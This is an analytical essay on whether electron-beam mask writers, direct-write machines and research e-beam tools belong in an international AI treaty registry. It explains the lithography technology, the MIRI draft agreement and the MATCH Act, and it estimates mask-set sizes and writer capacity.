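# Whether Electron-Beam Mask Writers and Research Electron-Beam Systems Belong in an AI Treaty Registry

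## Electron-beam tools, masks and the idea of a treaty registry

Electron-beam lithography draws very fine patterns with a focused beam of electrons. The beam changes the chemistry of a sensitive coating, called the resist, so that a developer liquid dissolves either the exposed parts or the unexposed ones. The remaining resist acts as a stencil for etching the surface underneath or laying down metal. The chip industry uses the method mostly to make masks, the patterned plates from which optical machines print chips. Universities and government laboratories use it for experimental devices. A few companies also sell machines that write circuit patterns directly onto wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made.

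Most proposals for an international agreement to limit AI development work through hardware. Frontier AI takes thousands of specialised chips and only a handful of plants can make them, so a treaty body that knows where the chips are, and where new ones come from, has a decent chance of noticing a forbidden project. One way to improve its chances is to keep an international registry of the machines that pattern chips, so that no state could secretly equip its own chip plant. The most advanced optical machines would obviously belong in the registry. It is harder to decide whether electron-beam tools do, because the name covers machines with very different jobs.

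### From design file to wafer

A modern chip is a stack of up to 100 patterned layers, according to *How microchips are made*, a guide from ASML, the Dutch company that builds the leading lithography machines. The designer produces a data file that gives the shapes on every layer. Following a single critical layer shows where electron beams are used. A critical layer is one whose features are too fine for cheaper, coarser patterning methods.

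The file for that layer goes first to a mask shop, which makes masks (also called photomasks or reticles). Semiconductor Engineering's *Next-Gen Mask Writer Race Begins* (2017) describes the steps there, which start with a blank. For ordinary optical lithography, the blank is a glass plate coated with an opaque film of chrome. For extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, it is a mirror of 40 to 50 alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum, because glass absorbs EUV light. A mask writer draws the layer's pattern in resist on the blank, and etching transfers the pattern into the plate. The shop inspects the finished mask, repairs the defects it can, mounts a thin protective membrane over the pattern and ships the mask to the chip factory, or fab.

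In the fab, the mask goes into a scanner, the optical machine that prints its pattern on wafers. ASML describes such a machine as essentially a projector. The pattern on the mask is four times larger than the one printed on the chip, and the optics shrink it as they project it onto a resist-coated wafer. The scanner prints one copy, shifts the wafer slightly, and repeats until copies cover the wafer. The fab then etches or fills the pattern, coats the wafer again and moves to the next layer with the next mask, repeating this process 100 times or more for a complete chip. EUV scanners print the finest layers, and deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners print the coarser ones. The masks for one design make up a mask set, with roughly one mask for each patterning step.

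In this chain, mask shops use electron beams to write masks, and the beam never exposes the production wafer. The shops use lasers to write masks for non-critical layers and reserve electron-beam writers for the smallest features. Spending ten hours writing one mask is practical because a scanner can then quickly copy its pattern onto many wafers.

### How the three kinds of tool write

A spot-beam tool, the usual research machine, draws a pattern with its beam rather like a pen. *Toward High‐Resolution Polymeric Neural Interfaces* (Karlsson‐Fernberg and Asplund, 2026), a tutorial for laboratories that make implants, describes the parts. An electron source is at the top of a vacuum column. Lenses below it narrow the beam, a blanker switches the beam on and off, and a deflector steers it with an electric field. The deflector can bend the beam only so far, so software divides the pattern into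 small write fields. The software also breaks the shapes inside each field into rectangles and trapezoids. The stage holds the sample still while the beam fills in one field, then moves the sample to the next, and a laser system tracks the position so that neighbouring fields join up.

The beam draws everything in sequence, which makes the writing time easy to work out. A resist needs a certain dose, the electric charge per unit area that will expose it, and the beam's current sets how fast that charge arrives. The time is therefore

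t = D × A / i

where D is the dose, A the area to expose and i the current. For an implant with 0.42 square centimetres of pattern, a dose of 300 microcoulombs per square centimetre and a current of 10 nanoamperes, Karlsson‐Fernberg and Asplund get about 3.5 hours. A larger current would shorten the job but also widen the spot. In exchange for the wait a laboratory gets resolution: JEOL USA, the American arm of a Japanese toolmaker, reports lines under 10 nanometres wide.

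Mask shops also relied on spot-beam machines until around the turn of the century, then moved to shaped-beam writers, which work more like an adjustable rubber stamp than a pen. The beam passes through two apertures in turn and gets through only where the openings overlap. Shifting the beam between them produces a rectangle or triangle of adjustable size, which the machine prints in one flash, or shot. A layout of straight wires and square contacts needs relatively few shots, so the mask is written quickly.

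Writing time in these machines rises with the number of shots per mask, which has grown. Features on advanced chips are smaller than the wavelength of deep ultraviolet light, so the light spreads and interferes on its way to the wafer. Mask makers compensate by distorting the mask pattern in advance. Some of the most effective distortions are curved, and a shaped-beam writer can only approximate a curve with a staircase of small rectangles, each a separate shot. In an industry survey that Semiconductor Engineering cited in 2017, average write times ran from 2.5 to 13 hours, and the worst masks took between 14 and 60 hours. To keep pace, NuFlare, the Japanese firm that had long supplied these tools, had raised the current density of its beam over a decade from 70 to 1,200 amperes per square centimetre, where it hit a physical limit.

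The multi-beam mask writer gets around the limit by writing with hundreds of thousands of beams at once. IMS Nanofabrication, an Austrian company, built the first. A single source produces one beam, which condenser lenses spread into a broad parallel stream. An aperture plate, a sheet with a grid of tiny holes, splits the stream into separate thin beams. In the MBMW-101, the production model of 2016, the grid measures 512 by 512, which gives the 262,144 beams listed in IMS Nanofabrication's *Our products*. Below the plate is the blanking chip, which has a hole for each beam, electrodes at each hole and circuitry to drive them. A voltage on a hole's electrodes deflects its beam into a stopping plate further down. Without the voltage, the beam continues to the mask. By timing the voltage, the machine can give any point a full dose, no dose or something in between.

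The beams that get through then enter projection optics that shrink the whole grid by a factor of 200. Since the grid covers 82 micrometres on the mask, it must be about 16 millimetres across at the plate, a size that chipmaking methods can easily produce. Each beam is only 20 nanometres wide when it reaches the mask, according to AEI, an electronics trade outlet. The stage moves the mask underneath, and a deflector positions the grid as it sweeps the pattern area. IMS sends the electrons through the delicate blanking chip at 5 kiloelectronvolts, then accelerates them to 50. NuFlare's rival machine, with about 250,000 beams, works in much the same way but keeps the electrons at 50 kiloelectronvolts throughout. *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* (Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer, 2026) reports that the newest IMS writer has 590,000 beams.

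With this design, the writing time does not depend on the pattern's complexity. Software turns the layout into pixels, and the grid of beams sweeps over every pixel whether or not there is anything to draw there. The pattern determines only which beams are open at each moment. An area of 104 by 130 millimetres, typical of an advanced mask, holds about 53 trillion pixels 16 nanometres on a side, or some 200 million for each of 250,000 beams. That number is the same for a plain grating and for complex curves. Franklin Kalk of the mask maker Toppan Photomasks said in 2016, in Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Beam Market Heats Up*, that the pattern's area determines the writing time as long as the data arrive on time.

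The proviso about data matters because the MBMW-101 needs 120 gigabits per second. A resist that needs a very high dose also takes longer to expose once the beam current can no longer keep up. Within those limits, IMS gives a write time of under ten hours. Trojer and colleagues, who work for IMS, estimate a more than tenfold advantage over shaped-beam tools for EUV masks of the 2-nanometre chip generation. Multi-beam writing is less useful for simple masks. Elmar Platzgummer, the head of IMS, said in 2017 that it made no sense for a mask that takes less than ten hours without it, although the company has since released a model for older chip generations.

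### Writing without a mask

All of these machines draw in resist, which can coat a wafer as readily as a mask blank. In direct writing, the beam patterns the wafer itself from the design data, without a mask or scanner. The advantage, as Chae, Park and Kang (2026) point out in *The Evolution of Lithography*, is that a new layout needs only a new file. The drawback is low throughput, because the beam has to draw every chip on every wafer separately.

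Research laboratories routinely write directly on small samples with electron beams. The American company Multibeam markets its *MBX-300* for production, and the machine uses an array of miniature electron columns to cover full wafers. Physics does not limit multi-beam mask writers to masks either. IMS said in 2014 that it had ideas for adapting its design to wafers using the same basic concept, according to remarks that a Semiconductor Engineering reporter later posted under the 2017 article. The adaptation would need several columns in parallel and eventually a cluster of machines, and IMS considered it a distraction for the time being.

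Shaped-beam machines are also used for research, so a tool's type does not reliably indicate its use. *Profile Study on Different Patterns in PMMA Bilayer Resist Configurations*, from October 2026, describes research patterning with one. *Electron beam lithography with feedback using in situ self-developed resist* noted in 2014 that most academic systems are built on a scanning electron microscope rather than designed for lithography, because that costs far less.

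### What a registry is for

A treaty registry is the treaty body's list of declared tools, with the type, serial number, owner and location of each. States supply the entries through declarations, which are formal reports of the tools they have. A treaty can require declarations without requiring inspections, which are visits to check what a state has.

Some arms control treaties have relied on declarations alone, while others have added inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) collects several examples. It is a draft agreement published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic if anyone builds it with present methods. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the parties handed over inventories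 of their capital ships and promised to notify one another of replacements. Under START I, the American–Soviet missile treaty of 1991, the parties exchanged the coordinates of their sites and allowed hundreds of inspections in the first few years.

Much of a registry's value comes from making it a breach to leave a tool undeclared. If an intelligence service finds such a tool, nobody has to prove what the owner was doing with it. A registry also records where each tool was last year, so the treaty body can ask where a missing one has gone. But it contains only what states choose to report, and a state that means to cheat will leave off the machine that matters. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose system is a frequent model for AI proposals, therefore does not rely on accounts alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes that system as a mix of accounting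 for declared nuclear material, on-site inspection, remote cameras, environmental sampling and satellite images. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly treats custody records along the chip supply chain, physical inspection of fabs and shared export controls as separate mechanisms.

So far the proposals have applied these ideas mainly to chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them and found a registry of chip locations in seven, inspections of chip plants in three and export controls on chipmaking equipment in only two. They judge that nobody could currently hide a plant able to make frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complicated. That could change if the computing power needed for a dangerous system keeps falling, because smaller and cruder plants would then matter. They think tracking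 the equipment as well as the chips would help then, though they expect hidden data centres to become a pressing problem sooner.

### Article VI of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft is a useful test case because its articles and definitions can be applied to a particular machine. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from May, still presents the draft as the institute's example. The draft would ban AI training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor nearly all AI chips. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the technical work.

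The register in Article V of the draft covers chips. Each party would list every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, give the location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and update the list at least every 90 days.

Article VI, on chip production, has no such list for tools and relies instead on monitoring and transfer controls. The technical body would coordinate the monitoring of AI chip plants and of "key inputs" to chip production, to track each new chip to a declared site and prevent anyone from setting up an unmonitored supply chain. AI chip production would stop wherever monitoring is not feasible. Chip transfers between parties would have a presumption of approval, but every sale or transfer of chipmaking equipment, even inside one country, would need the consensus of the Executive Council, after an assessment of the risk that the recipient diverts the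 machine or leaves the agreement. For transfers to states outside the agreement, the presumption would be denial.

The notes to the article give the reason for treating machines more strictly. An AI chip lasts a few years, while a plant can make chips for many years. Scher and colleagues worry most about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws. An earlier version of the text, then called a "treaty", gave the same reasoning on the website If Anyone Builds It.

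The notes name EUV lithography machines, which only ASML makes, as a key input to monitor, but do not mention masks, mask writers or electron beams. The draft's definition of AI chip manufacturing equipment covers anything used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips, including lithography equipment, and leaves the fuller list to an annex.

That definition gives no clear answer for electron-beam tools. A multi-beam mask writer doesn't pattern AI chips directly, but the EUV machines in the notes need masks to print them. A direct-writing machine could in principle pattern an AI chip on its own, but its owner may use it only for optical components or sensors. A university's spot-beam tool is also lithography equipment, but it mostly makes experimental devices. A separate article restricts some research on chip fabrication itself.

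The draft's restrictions on transferring a tool depend on how the tool is classified. If it counts as AI chip equipment, moving it between two laboratories in the same country would require the agreement of Washington and Beijing. If it counts as equipment for other advanced chips, which the draft defines as those of the 28-nanometre generation or finer, Article VI restricts only sales to non-parties, not transfers between parties.

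Transfer rules also do not cover machines that stay where they are. The technical body would learn of an electron-beam writer installed before the agreement took effect only if the annex listed it as a key input or the owner tried to sell it. A registry would record such machines, but it would place some burden on every owner it covered. The annex's drafters would have to decide which electron-beam tools, if any, states must declare, and whether declaring a tool also gives inspectors access to it.

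## Four answers: register all, mask writers only, by capability, or none

An annex to an agreement like the MIRI draft could list all electron-beam tools, only the mask writers, only tools above a set level of capability, or none.

| Answer | Mask writers | Production direct-writing machines | Research tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register all | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Mask writers only | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
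| By capability | Listed in full | Listed in full | Light declaration, or not listed |
| None | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposals into tables, none of which has a row for mask writers or any other electron-beam tool. When MIRI's papers give an example of a chipmaking machine, it is the EUV scanner. The four cases below are therefore reconstructed from related arguments about scanners, chip plants and chips.

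### Register every tool

The argument for a complete list starts from how a cheating state would shop for equipment.

1. A state that wants a hidden chip supply will look for patterning machines that the registry leaves out.
2. Any electron-beam lithography tool can draw a mask or a chip layer, however slowly, and a state can run many of them at once.
3. If the registry exempts some tools, inspectors who find an unlisted one must work out what it is and what it does. If the registry exempts none, the tool's absence from the list is already a breach.
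4. Declaring a tool costs its owner very little compared with the harm that a hidden chip plant could do.
5. Therefore states should declare every electron-beam lithography tool, including those in universities.

The closest support for registering all systems comes from *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The paper considers how a state might secretly make AI chips, including by installing undeclared chipmaking machines at a declared plant. Its suggested countermeasures include checking the plant's design for secret rooms and monitoring toolmakers' sales for undeclared purchases. With a complete registry, inspectors could calculate how many tools are missing by subtracting those scrapped and those declared from those sold. With exemptions, they would first have to sort every sale by type, and a dishonest buyer would have a reason to label a tool as exempt.

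The weak point in the case for a complete list is its assumption that the machines a partial list would miss are worth using. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that a control regime must cover capacity wherever there is enough of it to violate the agreement, which is less demanding than covering all capacity. The spot-beam tool in Karlsson-Fernberg and Asplund's implant example needed about 3.5 hours to expose less than half a square centimetre, so that case depends on whether slow tools together have enough capacity to violate the agreement.

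The drafters of a complete list would also have to decide whether to include scanning electron microscopes that haven't been converted for lithography, since most academic systems are built on such microscopes. Including them would add a great many instruments that have never patterned anything, but leaving them out would create the kind of gap the registry is meant to close, because they could be converted later.

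### Register mask writers only

Someone who thinks research tools are too slow to matter can still worry about masks.

1. Only optical scanners can print AI chips in numbers that matter.
2. Scanners need masks, and each new chip design needs a new set.
3. Only purpose-built mask writers can draw the most advanced masks in a practical time, and few plants own them.
4. If the treaty body knows where all those writers are, a state will struggle to equip a secret mask shop, and a secret scanner without masks prints nothing.
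5. Therefore states should declare mask writers and can leave other electron-beam tools out.

People already make this chokepoint argument about other parts of the industry. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) calls the concentration of the chip supply chain a governance asset. When chips come from a few sources, governments can track new ones more easily and have fewer plants to monitor. Barnett would use export controls to preserve that concentration, and argues that governments should at least let chipmaking equipment spread only to jurisdictions likely to comply with a future verification regime.

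Barnett's examples of concentrated inputs are EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. Advanced mask writers look similarly concentrated, since IMS and NuFlare are the established makers of multi-beam models. Extending the argument to mask writers is natural, but it goes beyond Barnett's examples.

A treaty could register mask shops instead of mask writers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes a supply-chain registry in which key parts of the industry would register their production facilities with a central verifier. An assessment of current bottlenecks would determine who has to register. A list of mask shops would be shorter than a list of writers and would suit a treaty body that wants to monitor what the shops make. But it would not show that a writer had left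 a shop or that someone had bought a writer for an unlisted site.

Either list records where a machine is, but not which patterns it has drawn. A declared writer could still make masks for an undeclared plant, so the argument is incomplete without some reason to think that monitoring the writers would reveal this. To rule out direct writing, the argument relies solely on the claim that only scanners can print AI chips in quantity. If that is wrong, someone could avoid the whole scheme by using a direct-writing machine, which needs no masks.

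### Register by capability

Drafters who doubt that claim, but don't want to put every university laboratory on a list, could set a threshold.

1. Electron-beam tools differ enormously in how much they could add to a hidden chip supply. Some have one beam, and the newest mask writer has 590,000.
2. Registration burdens owners, and inspection takes up inspectors' time, so the treaty body should concentrate on the tools that could add most.
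3. Measurable features, such as the number of beams, the beam current and the ability to handle full-size wafers, separate those tools from the rest.
4. An owner cannot easily upgrade a research tool past the dividing line without the maker or an inspector noticing.
5. Therefore mask writers and production direct-writing machines belong in the registry in full, while research tools need only a light declaration or none.

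AI governance already uses this kind of reasoning. The MIRI draft requires registration only for clusters of more than 16 H100s, and older arms control treaties also vary their requirements by item. Scher and Thiergart are similarly unsure whether the raw materials for chipmaking are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. The same doubt applies to a tool used mainly for implants and optical components.

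Thresholds can miss small facilities that work together, a weakness Scher and Thiergart discuss for data centres. They would exclude facilities too small for a large training run, but they warn that distributed training could split such a run across several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Monitoring might then have to extend to fairly small data centres.

Electron-beam tools could pose a worse version of the same problem. Data centres that share a training run have to exchange data constantly, but direct-writing tools can expose different wafers without being connected. A threshold for each tool would therefore miss a building full of tools that all fall just below it. One remedy is to count the combined capability at a site, but the treaty body would then have to know about the small tools too.

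This affects the choice between a light declaration and none. Under a light declaration, a laboratory might report a tool's type and address once and face no inspections, but hiding a tool would still breach the treaty. If research tools are exempt, the capability answer differs from the mask-writers-only answer only by including production machines for direct writing.

### Leave them all out

The argument for leaving electron-beam tools out of the registry is that listing them would add little to what a competent treaty body already knows, even though the tools matter to chipmaking.

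1. No electron-beam tool can supply AI chips in quantity by itself. A hidden supply also needs a large plant, scanners, HBM and advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory.
2. Few companies provide these things, and the plants are hard to hide.
3. A treaty body that watches them well will catch a hidden supply whether or not it has a list of electron-beam tools.
4. A treaty body that watches them badly will not make up for it with such a list.
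5. Registration costs owners and inspectors something.
6. Therefore the registry should leave electron-beam tools out.

Much of the literature fits this answer. Scher and colleagues suggest that monitoring start with HBM, processor dies and the later steps of packaging, testing and server assembly, along with key inputs such as EUV machines. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms make HBM and that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, dominates the packaging. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists surveillance to detect new chip plants, restrictions on EUV machines and silicon wafers, and inspections of existing plants. A government could also shut plants down, and others could confirm this from satellite images and electricity use. None of these measures requires anyone to know where an electron-beam tool is. But these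 are lists of good places to start, and the absence of electron-beam tools from them doesn't show that anyone considered the tools and judged them harmless.

Scher and Thiergart write that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and they think international rules combined with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt. They consider it highly feasible, within a year, for intelligence agencies to look for unregistered plants. They rate the feasibility of tracking parts and materials, from raw inputs to EUV machines, as medium, and say it would take one to three years to set up. The small number of experts would also constrain a secret project. They estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and that a state would find it very hard to build up cutting-edge production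 without them.

A cheating state may also not need to make chips at all. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at peak. At 40% of that rate, a run of 10^24 operations, the limit in the MIRI draft, takes about 29,000 chip-days, or some 320 chips for 90 days. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. They estimate that on the order of a million are unaccounted for, after allowing for those that investigators could trace. Hiding a few hundred existing chips is far easier than building a plant to make new ones. Barnett similarly judges that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold.

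That comparison holds best in a treaty's early years. Chips wear out and become outdated, so a state running a secret project for decades will eventually need new ones. The size of the plant it needs depends on where the treaty sets its limit. Two proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison ban only runs above 10^27 operations, a thousand times the MIRI limit. Such a run would take about 320,000 H100s on the same assumptions. The limits would also have to fall over time, because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. At those rates, a thousandfold cut would take between just under two years and a little over six, although the regime Barnett describes would restrict AI research to slow this down.

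As the limit falls, the covert plants that Koopmanschap and Barten rule out today become feasible, and tracking equipment becomes more useful. Even so, they expect such a plant to be bigger and easier to find than the hidden data centre it supplies. Barnett also considers a new manufacturing method that could make AI chips without enormous plants, but calls this speculative and unlikely in the near term because new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature.

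So the case for leaving the tools out is good for now but may weaken. If the registry opens only when covert plants become feasible, its staff will have to trace machines that changed hands years earlier. Declaring the tools at the start would take little effort and avoid that search. Whether it is worth doing depends partly on how many tools there are and how long they last.

### What the MATCH Act singles out

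When governments write export controls, they already decide which chipmaking machines matter most. The leading current example is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, an American bill that would write controls on chipmaking equipment into law and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt them too. Export controls show which tools legislators regard as bottlenecks, although they keep machines out of certain countries and don't record who owns each one.

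The bill introduced in April 2026 would have banned exports of DUV scanners to all of China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. ChinaTalk's account of the bill, *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, lists the main equipment as EUV and DUV lithography, deposition tools, etchers, wafer handlers, testers and measuring tools, and does not include mask writers.

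The amended bill does not name them either. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), from April, defines "key chokepoint" equipment with a general test. Officials must find that no country of concern, a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, makes the item in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The text suggests candidates including deep ultraviolet light sources, optics, lasers and the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers in place. It also adds, by number alone, everything in two entries of the American export control list, 3B001 and 3B002, and equipment that meets most of the parameters of a third, 3B993.f.1.

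The April text also includes equipment that already needs an American or allied licence under a presumption of denial. The June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), drops that clause and keeps the three entries. It would therefore cover a mask writer if the technical wording of those entries does, or if officials later decide that the machine passes the general test.

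This resembles registration by capability because the entries set technical parameters, but the general test is whether a rival can already make the item itself. That test makes sense for a country that wants to deny equipment to China, but the members of a treaty with China as a founding party need to know what a machine could do in secret, whoever built it. The bill would require officials to send Congress a yearly list of chokepoint equipment and of the important chip plants in countries of concern. The list would cover types of machine and particular sites, but not individual tools.

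The bill would require a licence to service equipment at those plants, which supports the view that scanners are easier to watch. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at chip plants to calibrate machines and replace parts, and that some experts think the tools would stop working within a year without this help. A secret plant would need the same help. According to ChinaTalk, a ban probably wouldn't stop China's plants, because the companies hire many of their engineers locally and the plants could employ them directly. Replacement parts would be harder to get, especially for lithography machines, where Chinese alternatives are weakest.

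The bill was not yet law as of 5 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his endorsement was the last approval the measures needed and that Congress might release the defence bill within days.

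Allied governments still object. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, describes the Dutch government's complaint that the bill's reach beyond American territory is unacceptable. The bill gives allies 150 days to match the American rules, whereas both House amendments allow 240. Anyone drafting a treaty annex could face similar objections, since even close allies disagree about who may control a machine that one of them makes.

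### Five questions of fact

The four answers disagree partly about how much risk to accept, which evidence alone won't settle. They also depend on five questions of fact.

1. Would watching mask writers expose hidden chip production? The mask-writers-only answer needs them to reveal something that scanners and chip plants do not. If they reveal nothing extra, the case for leaving them out gets stronger.
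2. How many AI chips could direct writing produce? A useful number would undermine both the mask-writers-only answer and the case for leaving everything out. A negligible one would remove the main reason to register production direct-writing machines, and most of the reason to list research tools.
3. How many electron-beam tools exist, and can inspectors tell them apart? A complete list is practical only if the number is manageable, and a capability threshold works only if a tool's features reliably show which side of the line it is on.
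4. What would inspection take? A registry that nobody checks is cheap but easy to cheat. If checking a tool means exposing a chipmaker's designs or posting inspectors in hundreds of laboratories, states may refuse to join.
5. What would registration cost science? The case for a complete list assumes that the burden on each owner is small. For a university, that depends on whether registration means one form or a foreign government's consent each time a tool changes hands.

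## Would watching mask writers expose hidden chip production?

A scanner can print only what is already drawn on a mask, so the mask-writers-only argument is right that a hidden chip plant using scanners would need a source of masks. But the plant would not need many. One advanced design takes about 70 to 115 masks, which a single modern writer can draw in four to seven weeks. A registry that missed one working writer could therefore miss the plant's entire mask supply. Even with a complete registry, the treaty body would not know what each writer had been drawing.

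### Masks in a set

Mask makers surveyed in 2017 reported an average of 76 masks per set for chips between the 7- and 11-nanometre generations, and 25 for chips of the 130-nanometre generation and older, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey*. Nvidia says its H100 takes 89 masks, as Tom's Hardware's *New chip crunch looming* reported. Outsiders have estimated the number for each process at TSMC, which makes the H100. The figures below come from WikiChip's *5 nm lithography process*, AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* and the chip-industry site SemiWiki.

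| TSMC process | SemiWiki | WikiChip | AnandTech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm, without EUV | 78 | about 87 | 90–95 |
| 5 nm, with EUV | 70 | about 81 | 75–80 |
| 5 nm, if TSMC had not used EUV | no figure | about 115 | more than 110 |

The number of masks drops from the first row to the second because of EUV. Without EUV, a plant has to split each of its finest layers across several masks and expose them one after another, a method called multi-patterning. WikiChip estimates that 11 to 13 EUV masks in the 5-nanometre process replaced about 35 masks for immersion scanners, the DUV machines that print through a film of water. Aki Fujimura, who heads the mask software company D2S, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* that some mask sets had passed 100 masks before EUV arrived.

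### What one writer can make

Write times depend on the machine and the job, and published figures can differ even for the same model. IMS states 3 to 5 hours per mask for its MBMW-100 Flex, the multi-beam model for older chip generations. Tekscend Photomask (2024), the mask maker formerly called Toppan Photomasks, states 7 to 12 hours for the Flex it installed in Dresden. Neither company explains the difference. Pattern complexity can't be the reason, since it doesn't affect a multi-beam writer's speed.

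More likely, the two figures describe different work. IMS quotes its range for masks of the 32- to 10-nanometre generations and says the time depends on which of three write modes the owner picks. Tekscend mentions complex designs from advanced optical masks up to EUV, which may need a slower mode or a resist that takes a higher dose. Tekscend may also be counting set-up time. Whatever the reason, a treaty body could not work out a mask writer's capacity from its model name. A Flex that never stopped would write 2,920 masks a year at 3 hours each, but 730 at 12 hours each.

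An advanced mask takes roughly ten hours to write. The eBeam Initiative (2020), an industry forum, surveyed ten mask makers and found that their multi-beam writers averaged 12.14 hours per mask. NuFlare's newer MBM-3000 takes ten, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Beam Writers Are Driving EUV Mask Development*. At ten hours a mask, a machine running nonstop makes 876 masks a year, or about 11 sets of 80. Maintenance and rejects reduce this, but at half that output one machine would still supply masks for five new designs a year.

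A hidden plant would probably want fewer mask sets. It would need one for its AI processor, more if it makes its own memory, and replacements when engineers find mistakes. Platzgummer of IMS said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Beam Mask Writing Finally Comes Of Age* that a redesign can mean printing many layers' masks again. If the plant used six full sets in its first year, it would need 480 masks and 4,800 hours of writing, a little over half a year on one machine.

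### How long the masks last

The plant would be unlikely to wear its masks out. Chen estimates in *Mask Contamination* that an EUV mask needs cleaning after about 20,000 wafers and survives about ten cleanings, so one mask should print some 200,000 wafers. A busy commercial plant would go through two a year. Optical masks last about five times as long, which would be around a million wafers. They need cleaning too. Entegris, a supplier of contamination-control products, worked with a Taiwanese memory plant that was aiming for 20,000 wafers before a chemical haze built up on its DUV masks.

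Chen's EUV figure may be pessimistic. According to AnandTech's *TSMC Manufacturing Update*, TSMC was already forecasting that its EUV masks would last roughly as long as its DUV masks in 2021. The disagreement hardly matters for a treaty, because a covert programme would stay well below either limit.

A wafer has room for roughly 60 chips the size of an H100. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, puts yields at the Chinese chipmaker SMIC's 5-nanometre process as low as 20%, which would leave 12 working chips per wafer. At that yield, the 320 or so H100s needed for a 90-day run at the MIRI draft's limit would take 27 wafers, and the 320,000 needed at a limit a thousand times higher would take about 27,000. A cruder process would give slower chips, so the plant would have to make more, but even four times as many wafers would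 not wear out one set of masks.

Missing a mask writer is therefore a different kind of failure from missing a scanner. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that a common immersion scanner could in theory make at most 2.4 million wafer passes a year. If each wafer needs about 100 passes, the scanner can finish at most 24,000 wafers a year, and a state that wants twice as many has to hide a second one. One undeclared mask writer could supply a plant with one scanner or several, because making more chips of the same design takes few extra masks. A list of 98% of scanners would still limit what a cheating state can make, but a list of 98% of mask writers may not, if the missing machine works.

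### China's 7-nanometre chips and the older writers

Listing only multi-beam mask writers, which are few, expensive and recent, would add a second check on EUV chip production, where a treaty's controls would already be strongest. The eBeam Initiative reports that practically all production EUV masks come from multi-beam writers. *12th eBeam initiative survey reports semiconductor industry* (Fujimura and Willis, 2024) reports that 95% of the industry experts surveyed agreed that EUV masks need them. But an EUV mask is useless without an EUV scanner, and any treaty would already put those scanners at the top of its list.

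A second check would help more with DUV, which is also where the multi-beam list has its gap. SMIC has shown that a plant can make fairly advanced chips without EUV. James recounts in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that the analysis firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone when it launched and found a processor from SMIC's second-generation 7-nanometre process, which used multi-patterning. A second Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, has reportedly started 7-nanometre production too, and heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* suggests that it may be using older ASML scanners in the same way.

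According to Fedasiuk and Torres, a modern 7-nanometre logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a plant using DUV must pattern each of the dozen or so most critical layers two or four times. That implies between 24 and 48 masks for those layers alone. *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, by chentfred, explains a SMIC patent application in which one mask lays down the starting lines for a dense wiring layer, and finishing the dense part of the layer can take up to four more.

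Multi-patterning needs many masks, but each one can be simpler than an EUV mask. *Electron beam mask writer EBM-9500 for logic 7nm node generation* (Matsui, Kamikubo and colleagues, 2016) describes a shaped-beam writer that NuFlare designed for this market. Matsui and colleagues argued that immersion light cannot resolve very fine detail, so there is no point in putting ever finer detail on the mask. They therefore expected shot counts to rise sharply only on the critical layers and to stay stable on the rest, where a single beam would remain fast enough. They also reported strong demand for single-beam writers from makers of 7-nanometre logic.

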